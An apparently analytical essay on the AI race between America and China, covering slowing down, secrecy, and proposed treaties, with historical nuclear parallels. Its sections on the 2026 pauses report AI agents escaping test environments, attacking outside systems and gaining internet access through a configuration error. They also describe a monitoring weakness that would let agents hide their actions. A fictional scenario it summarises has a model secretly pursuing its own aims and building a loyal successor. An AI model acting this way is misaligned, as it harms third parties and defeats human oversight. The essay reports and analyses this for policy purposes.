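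York's argument depends on America having time to respond after it detected a Soviet test. American aircraft could collect the radioactive debris, and turning an experimental device into a usable weapon took a long time. The first American device weighed more than 70 tons. A state that held back on AI might get no such warning, because a training run leaves no debris and the finished system may be ready to use almost at once. But America's other weapons would still deter an attack, as they would have in 1950, unless the new system could disable them.

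### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can also slow down without stopping, by using part of its lead to test its systems and learn to control them. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" the lead. He thinks America might have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its compute to safety research. America would still be about 18 months ahead after that delay if it started with a two-year lead, but he expects it to race on without any margin for safety if its lead is only two months. He doubts that a treaty could work instead, because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also understand what they could gain by cheating.

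The best-known recent proposal for slowing down is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of a leading AI company. Amodei argues that companies must slow how fast they make models more capable, because AI has begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet. He would let training continue. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on their rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

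Amodei thinks democracies should slow down by no more than their lead, because he fears Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against model theft and unauthorized distillation. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

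In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI. By then, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Amodei has a commercial interest in such limits, since slowing everyone could protect the companies already in front, though it would also slow his own company.

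He hopes slowing down will gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but the measured lead may be too short for that. A leader working at half speed loses half a month of its lead every month, so a seven-month lead would last 14 months if China kept up its present pace. Gaining one extra year at half speed takes two years.

If American companies slowed down, China might not keep up its present pace, because it would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the average of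 about seven months that Epoch AI has measured. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to learn from older ones, and the true gap might not shrink.

That argument works best for delays in releasing finished models. Such delays would do little about danger inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked outside systems during a test, before any release. Limits on research would address that danger, but ChinaTalk expects them to cause America to lose a good part of its lead, though probably not all of it.

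Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks America can accept those limits because its main advantage is in chips. He puts America's compute at nine times China's. If China used half of its compute for research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much left as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces. He also estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one and might do research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's research with less than a third of its own compute and use much of the rest for safety.

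A leader that only matches its rival's research can still lose its lead, however, because the rival also copies. In Gan's model, copying accounts for about 81% of the follower's progress at first. If the leader used twice as much compute for research as the follower, its research might be about 1.4 times as fast. In a simplified version of the model, it would then never lose the lead, but the gap would shrink to about a tenth of its original size. Parrack wants America to use the extra time to protect its laboratories against spies and distillation, and his plan depends on that protection.

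### How large a lead would be enough

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want America to widen its lead before or while it slows down, but neither gives a figure for how large a lead is enough. Qian found that people in Washington had no figure either, and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. The necessary lead depends on how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows, and on how hard the rival is trying to catch up. Cutting off the rival's chips may make it try harder, and the leader would then want a larger lead.

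The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a similar criticism using a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the column, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm to itself from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not change that expectation. On this view, America would do better to share evidence of dangerous AI behavior with China, an idea that gets only one sentence in Amodei's essay. But a chip shortage could still make the sprint too slow to succeed, which would be enough for Amodei's argument.

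A government could answer Qian's objection by committing in advance, for example, to slow down whenever independent tests show that its lead exceeds nine months. That commitment would have to come from President Trump, who has opposed any slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese response to Amodei's proposal was also hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the state-run Global Times as calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

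### When a slower leader makes the world less safe

Some ways of slowing down make the leader's own program safer but increase the danger to everyone. Gan reaches this result in an example with two countries. The leader has the same figures as in his three-company example, 18 months of development at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. The follower starts six months behind, never slows down, and learns about safety half as fast. Gan assumes that the danger from both programs ends when either country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its system to stop the other.

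These are the chances of a global catastrophe under different policies for the leader. The last two columns divide each total by the program that causes the catastrophe, and some don't add up exactly because of rounding:

| Leader's policy | Total | From the leader | From the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Slow down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
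| Use only older models to do research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Full speed, with 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Pause for 12 months and use the compute to serve customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Pause for 12 months and use the compute for safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |

The risk ceiling cuts the danger from the leader's program from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models cuts it to 68%, so a regulator who ignored the follower would approve of both. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to almost catch up, using a system that it understands less well, and the world has two dangerous programs for longer. A speed limit on self-improvement, like the one Amodei proposes, might have the same problem if it took effect only once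 AI was doing most of the research.

In Gan's model, a pause helps little unless the leader uses it for safety work. The two 12-month pauses differ only in how the leader uses its compute, but the chance of catastrophe is 29% with the pause used for safety work and 71% with the other. The better pause also comes at the start, before the systems are very dangerous.

All these percentages follow from invented inputs, and they depend most on the assumption that the winner ends the danger. If the follower's program continues after the leader finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and still 94% after the pause with safety work. It falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. A leader that can't stop its rival's program therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research, even if it keeps everything else secret.

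### The choice in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors, has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading program slows down. In late 2027, a leading American company finds signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly pursuing its own aims. A Chinese program that stole an earlier model is about two months behind. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

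In one ending, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. The government gives the successor more and more power because it fears China, and in 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. The company brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and returns to an older system whose reasoning people can read. The American government transfers rival companies' compute to the project to protect its lead. The company then builds a superintelligence that obeys its operators, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

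The second ending contradicts Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-month lead leaves no room for safety. It turns out well because the writers assume researchers catch the deception in time, solve the control problem within months, and work in a country, America, with far more chips than its rival. If any of these assumptions were wrong, slowing down could end in defeat or in the same disaster. Kokotajlo and his coauthors say they don't recommend the slower path as a plan. The scenario is more useful for showing how the decision might look to people with ambiguous evidence of danger and a rival close behind.

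### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI was one of two companies that stopped some of their work in 2026. In mid-July, its agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. In early August, OpenAI also concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

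OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, then let such work resume case by case. New monitoring improved OpenAI's ability to halt work later. It would alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior, and they were to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring raised the computing power needed for the work it covered by about 20%.

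Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and the company fixed these before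 it resumed.

No public evidence shows that a rival sped up because of these pauses. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, around the time of the first pause, but it must have done much of the work earlier. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about an eighth of a seven-month lead, and other American companies continued most of their work. The pauses were therefore too short to show how a rival would respond to a long one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. A company can promise this more easily when it expects to resume within weeks. Anthropic has warned that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations'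 *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

OpenAI spent much of the time keeping its agents contained, a narrower task than making sure they don't want to escape. Even that work was hard for outsiders to confirm. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

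According to Parrack, the forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. He suggests that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks and been no slower overall. This is plausible for a company whose accidents are public and whose customers can complain. A secret government program might not stop after an accident, in which case a careful rival would gain nothing by avoiding one.

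## Keeping the capability secret

A leading state that won't slow down can still try to keep its rivals from learning enough to follow. It could hide the system's existence, the method used to build it, its weights, or its uses. The state can lose one of these secrets and keep the rest, and each secret delays rivals by a different amount of time.

### What a leader can hide

Rivals have little reason to fund a crash program if they don't know the capability is possible, so hiding the system's existence could gain the leader years. But a single informer or any open use of the system can end the secret in a day.

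If rivals know about the system but not the method, they have to work out the method themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), states that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the compute a language model needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower that missed a year of progress and made none of its own would need roughly 2.8 times as much compute for the same result. If it started with a ninth of the leader's compute, it would have the equivalent of about a twenty-fifth. The real handicap would be smaller, because followers do their own research and read what others publish.

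Methods tend to leak gradually. While the leader keeps the model's weights secure, a rival needs the full time to catch up, but a single theft of the weights ends that delay. Stolen weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

A state can sometimes hide how it uses a capability for much longer. British codebreakers read German messages for most of the Second World War, but the public learned of it only in 1974. To protect the secret, British commanders in the Mediterranean sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy before attacking it, so the enemy would think the plane had found it. The leading state could disguise AI-assisted spying in a similar way, but it could act only on information it could plausibly have got by other means. If it caused a blackout in a rival's capital, it could not hide the blackout, though it might hide its own role.

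### Bohr's plea for early openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British then told him about the atomic bomb project. He wanted America and Britain to raise the subject with the Soviet Union, their ally, before the bomb was ready. In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) quoted the memorandum he had written for President Roosevelt in July 1944, in which he warned that any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

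Bohr reasoned that only unusual openness about science, industry and military preparations could prevent a secret arms race. No government would allow such openness without a guarantee of its own security, so the powers would have to agree on openness and security together. He thought they were most likely to agree while they were still fighting on the same side. In March 1945 he added that if the leading state waited until others had begun preparations, its offer would look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

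He suggested that governments begin by discussing what each would do if physics made such a weapon possible, without handing over the design. Scientists everywhere already knew of that possibility in outline. Full access to discoveries and factories would come later, as part of a system of control.

Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly, but Roosevelt gave him a long and friendlier hearing in August. On 19 September the two leaders turned him down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), named after the British code name for the project, they rejected the idea of informing the world, insisted on "the utmost secrecy", and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

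By then, Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for three years, so the refusal hid little from Stalin. When President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him in July 1945, Stalin barely reacted. Telling him a year earlier would have done America very little harm, but it might not have achieved much either. Stalin wanted a bomb of his own, and Bohr's plan required one of the most closed governments in the world to open its factories to inspectors.

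### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, advised the government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect America for a few years at most, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. The scientists thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and eight to ten to draw level if America kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, so the lower estimate was about right.

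Franck and colleagues gave different advice depending on whether an international agreement was possible. If it was, they thought America should show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offer to give it up. If it wasn't, they thought America should delay revealing the bomb. They expected America to have a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and thought that until then rivals would join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork".

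Soviet behavior suggests that spies' reports alone may not convince a rival to hurry. Soviet leaders had such reports but felt no urgency even when the first American test was near, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York summary (1995) of David Holloway's research. They came to see the matter as urgent after the bombing of Hiroshima.

The government followed neither piece of advice. A panel of senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. Hiding the bomb would also have meant giving up its use against Japan and its value as a deterrent. A leader with a powerful AI system would face the same difficulty, because the system can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

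### What America published after Hiroshima

Supporters of both openness and secrecy wanted the Smyth Report, which came out on 12 August 1945. Its author, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, thought citizens needed the facts to judge policy. General Groves wanted an official limit on what the Manhattan Project's former workers could say. His foreword threatened penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed more.

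*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Groves and his advisers chose what to leave out of the report. They allowed basic nuclear physics but removed bomb design and plutonium metallurgy. The report had two paragraphs on Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves also asked for more scientists to be named, because he feared that people who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

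In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, written in the early 1960s, Smyth argued that the bombing of Hiroshima was "the great disclosure" because it proved that an atomic bomb could be made. He doubted that his report or the spies had helped other countries much compared with that proof and the basic physics. He noted that the United States had published nothing official about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one quickly.

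Smyth was defending his own work, and he treated a delay of "even a year or two" as unimportant. Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union two or three years. If so, perfect secrecy would have extended America's four-year monopoly to six or seven years. A leader in AI that is only months ahead would greatly value two more years.

Wartime security kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, according to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995), by the US Department of Energy's history office. Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015) reports that Groves's officers tapped telephones and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. Germany and Japan had few agents in America, while the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, had many sympathizers there.

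### Guarding weights and methods

In a 2024 report for RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of protection according to the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
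| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

A state racing to copy a decisive system would make stealing it a top priority, so the leader would need Security Level 5 (SL5). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. The standard assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

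No laboratory is publicly known to meet SL5. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and that perhaps a few had started on parts of SL4. The laboratories may have improved since, but if this one person's impression is still roughly right, a government that took over a leading company's program would inherit weights that a rival intelligence service could probably steal, if it had not already done so.

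Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways methods can leak, including a casual conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted thought even weak attackers could exploit human carelessness. The main defense is to let each person know only part of the work. At the two highest security levels, staff might work in isolated, shielded buildings, go through government vetting, and accept limits on travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and need government help, so a leader that waited until it had a decisive system would be too late.

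Rules that keep researchers from talking to each other also slow research, since people repeat each other's mistakes. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss the bomb freely among themselves, which probably sped up the work. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

### How rivals might notice a hidden program

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American journals for responses to his work on fission. He found that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. Rivals could similarly detect a hidden AI program if well-known researchers stopped publishing or a company stopped releasing models.

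A large program's equipment could also reveal it. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 of the AI chips that Nvidia sold in 2023 draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment at a site of that size. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so people in the industry might notice if a very large order went unaccounted for. Makers of transformers and cooling systems, and customers waiting behind the government's orders, might notice too.

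These signs are better evidence of a program's size than of its purpose. A government could use existing commercial data centers, which look much the same from outside whether they are used to serve customers or to train a secret model. Programs should also get easier to hide as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a training run that takes 140 megawatts today would take about 50 in a year.

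Even a very large project can go unnoticed. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and was comparable in size to the American car industry, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, yet most Americans were astounded to learn of it in August 1945. Wartime censorship helped keep it secret, as did the absence of satellites. But a leading AI company employs only thousands of people, so a secret AI program would have far fewer people to keep quiet.

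### Restricting access without hiding the model

The American and Chinese restrictions of 2026 have mostly denied people access to models whose existence was public. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, called Project Glasswing, gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Rivals also learned from the release that the capability worked and that they couldn't have it.

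Government testing before release is voluntary under the White House's June order, but companies may have less choice in practice. ChinaTalk quotes a description of the American system after Mythos as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". If that is accurate, the American government could learn what a new model can do weeks before foreign governments or the public.

China may be moving the same way. Its regulators were reportedly considering limits on overseas access in July. At the World AI Conference that month, Xi Jinping praised openness but called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

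ChinaTalk has imagined what Beijing might do with a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. In one scenario, ministries and key state companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security looks for ways into foreign ones. In another, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumors. Neither scenario is evidence of Chinese plans, but the first shows why limited release doesn't reassure a rival. Beijing has just as much trouble telling whether the organizations with access to Mythos are only defending themselves.

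### The price of secrecy

Bostrom's best-known argument against openness in AI is that it would take away the leader's option to pause. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, competitors would differ only in computing power and data, and more of them would be near the front. If making a system controllable took six months of work after everything else was finished, a leader with rivals a few weeks behind would lose its lead by doing that work, and in a large enough group somebody would skip it. The same applies if the only safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

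Bostrom also gave reasons for openness. Secrecy keeps outsiders from making an AI system either safer or more powerful, and these effects might cancel out, but he suspected that safety would suffer more. Developers soon find out if their system is less capable than they thought, but they can go on believing that it is safe until something goes wrong. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company had missed. A secret state program could have outside experts with security clearances review its work, but the officials running the program would choose the reviewers.

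Secrecy can also lead rivals to assume the worst. After 1991 Iraq secretly got rid of most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have some. An American-led coalition invaded in 2003, largely because it believed he did, and found no stockpiles. If a state hides a modest AI program, rivals may similarly overestimate it, and the state can't offer to limit a program it denies having.

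Secret programs leave big decisions to very few people. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, agreed not to look into the Hanford plant. He learned what it was for only when he became president. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that America would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. Two days later, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, warned Truman that America could not remain the only country able to build them. Truman had been in office for 13 days, and he could not consult Congress or the public. Somebody had also misfiled the American copy of Roosevelt's agreement with Churchill, so officials later had to ask the British for theirs.

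*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) notes that many people fear leaving the power to create AGI and choose its values in a few hands. Openness might not prevent that concentration of power. Bostrom pointed out that if everyone had the algorithms, influence would go to whoever had the most computing power, often existing governments and large companies. If computing power were plentiful and only one last idea were missing, a small group could still find that idea first and take control.

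The main objection to openness in an arms race is that it speeds up followers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) treats this as an economic benefit, because firms behind the leaders can learn quickly and compete. For a leading state, faster followers leave less time for safety work. Bostrom considered being open early and closing later, when the danger was greater. But rivals would know that the leader could close at any time, so early openness would not convince them that the leader meant to share the final benefits.

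He therefore distinguished between kinds of information. He thought developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals and how they are governed, but that openness about code and scientific methods could become dangerous near the end of the race. This fits the nuclear record fairly well, since Bohr also wanted to discuss the danger before sharing the technical details.

Bostrom was less sure about disclosing what a system can do. Disclosure would help other governments prepare and might prevent a panic over rumors, but Hiroshima suggests that proof of success makes a rival hurry. A government that took over a leading AI company could no longer choose complete silence, because rivals already follow that company's releases and would notice if they stopped.

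## Agreements proposed between rival states

A leading state that can't keep its capability secret can offer to limit it or give it up if rivals agree not to build their own. The United States made such an offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### America's offer to give up the bomb

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American offer of international control through several drafts. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed that countries first share basic science through a United Nations agency. They would then accept UN inspections while gradually exchanging more sensitive information, and at the end America would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had favored a tougher line but adopted a version of this plan after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviet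 Union. In December Stalin agreed that the UN should set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote a more ambitious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still have their own nuclear power stations, using fuel the authority had treated to make it useless for weapons. People then believed such a treatment worked, but none does. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would end up with most of them if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

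Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented America on the new UN commission, made the plan harsher. When he presented it on 14 June 1946, he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Baruch's version also returned most mining and refining to private companies.

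### Who would go first

Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and America would give up little until later. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets about its uranium and factories, and America could then have abandoned the plan while losing almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". American generals could also have used the survey to choose bombing targets.

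The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only America had any. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would supervise the system with the veto intact. The Soviet Union was building a bomb at the time, and America would have had to disarm before it could find out.

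The United States and the Soviet Union were each asking the other to take the first irreversible step. Small alternating steps can reduce this problem. If the United States had given up a tenth of its bombs each time the Soviet Union opened a tenth of its factories, neither would have risked more than a tenth at a time. But a state can't take back the location of a uranium mine after revealing it. Much of what AI rivals would exchange, such as training methods and the locations of data centers, is also information they couldn't take back.

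Baruch fought hardest to remove the veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe think removing it probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only serious punishment would be the threat of war, and other countries could threaten war without a vote.

### Why the talks failed

In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the other countries took as a veto. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to the online essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed.

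Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. Distrust had been growing since early 1945. In the months before Baruch's speech, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, and Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the deadline for leaving. By the middle of 1946 the American government had lost any hope it had in the talks and was continuing them for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, and information about the American program. Both countries kept working on bombs throughout, so a fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan.

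Zaidi and Dafoe find it somewhat encouraging for agreements on AI that Washington made the offer at all. A frightening technology and a political crisis can turn an extreme proposal into official policy, and even officials who care mainly about national power may support it. But that support can be shallow, and some officials may back a plan because they expect the other side to refuse it.

They also list differences that make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop most of it, it is already valuable throughout the economy, and its dangers are less visible. AI also has no obvious point at which more stops being useful, whereas additional nuclear weapons add little to a state's security once it can reliably retaliate. However, they thought the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other and had fewer directly opposed interests than the United States and the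 Soviet Union did in 1946, though they wrote this before the United States cut China off from the most advanced chips. They also warn that the 1946 case is a single example, which might have gone differently after one large shock.

### A treaty to stop before superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a full draft treaty for AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a worldwide halt. America and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan, the main producer of AI chips, could accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear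 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Leading companies already exceed the limit. DeepSeek used about three times that many calculations to train its V3 model, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that OpenAI used about 66 times the limit for GPT-5. Governments would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to declared sites. A secret project with 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level.

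Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. They dislike the idea but cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a permitted training run of 10²⁴ calculations would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, nearly four times the estimate for GPT-5. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check that researchers obey such restrictions.

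The draft would let people keep using the models they already have, and owners could train those models further with up to 10²³ calculations. This is sensible if governments sign before anyone has a dangerous system, as Scher and colleagues want. They acknowledge that once a system is dangerous merely to run, a treaty would need stricter controls on how people use models. If America built a decisive system and then offered China this treaty, China would have little reason to accept, because it would be promising not to build such a system while America could keep running its own.

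Unlike Baruch's 1946 plan, the draft would give America and China each a veto over almost everything, including surprise inspections, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. But any member with credible evidence of a violation could sabotage or attack a project, and the council would judge the attack afterward. As under Baruch's plan, the veto would not protect a violator from the most serious punishment.

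The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had shown over many years that they could make AI share human aims, and an internationally monitored project could continue the work carefully. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but first it would have to surrender its large chip clusters or make them unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could still attack it. A great power that had decided to leave would probably ignore these conditions. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty.

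Even if everyone obeyed the draft agreement, states would give up useful technology, and governments could abuse its powers to track researchers and centralize computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They admit that neither America nor China is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with smaller measures that build trust.

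### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, would rather slow AI development than stop it. Its *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, recommend the plan but do not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

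*A short summary of AI 2040*, a reader's guide, describes an agreement that begins with each country declaring its chips and data centers. The world stops all new training while negotiators work out the rules. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. A government that dislikes a line of research can see the work and ask for a ban. The companies keep their model weights private because a secret project with a copy could build superintelligence very quickly. In the scenario's forecast, AI at the level of top experts needs only two months to produce it.

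In the scenario, China also builds its new data centers in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that the rival's forces can easily reach them if the agreement collapses. Each country would destroy its own machines before letting the other capture them. By contrast, the consultants of 1946 wanted every major country to be left with some of the plants. Larsen concedes that the extra data centers would make a renewed race faster if nobody destroyed them in time. He thinks building them makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and if inspection and destruction both work reliably.

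According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also aims to spread power across more companies and countries. Life would still change very quickly during this slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered a complete stop, which they call Plan S. They think even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within about ten years, and the race would then resume, perhaps when relations were worse. A longer stop would also give secret projects more time. They would prefer Plan S if they expected the agreement to last and thought that building stronger AI early in the agreement would do little for safety. They therefore disagree with Scher and colleagues mostly about how long rival governments can keep an agreement and whether researchers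 need more capable systems to learn how to control them. The first depends on the politics of the 2030s, which nobody can forecast well. On the second, Scher and colleagues reasonably argue that the systems researchers would study might already be dangerous.

Some critics of Plan A think any slowdown is a mistake. Semafor reported that some dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Even if they are right, a government could still want the plan simply to avoid losing a race.

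### One project for everyone

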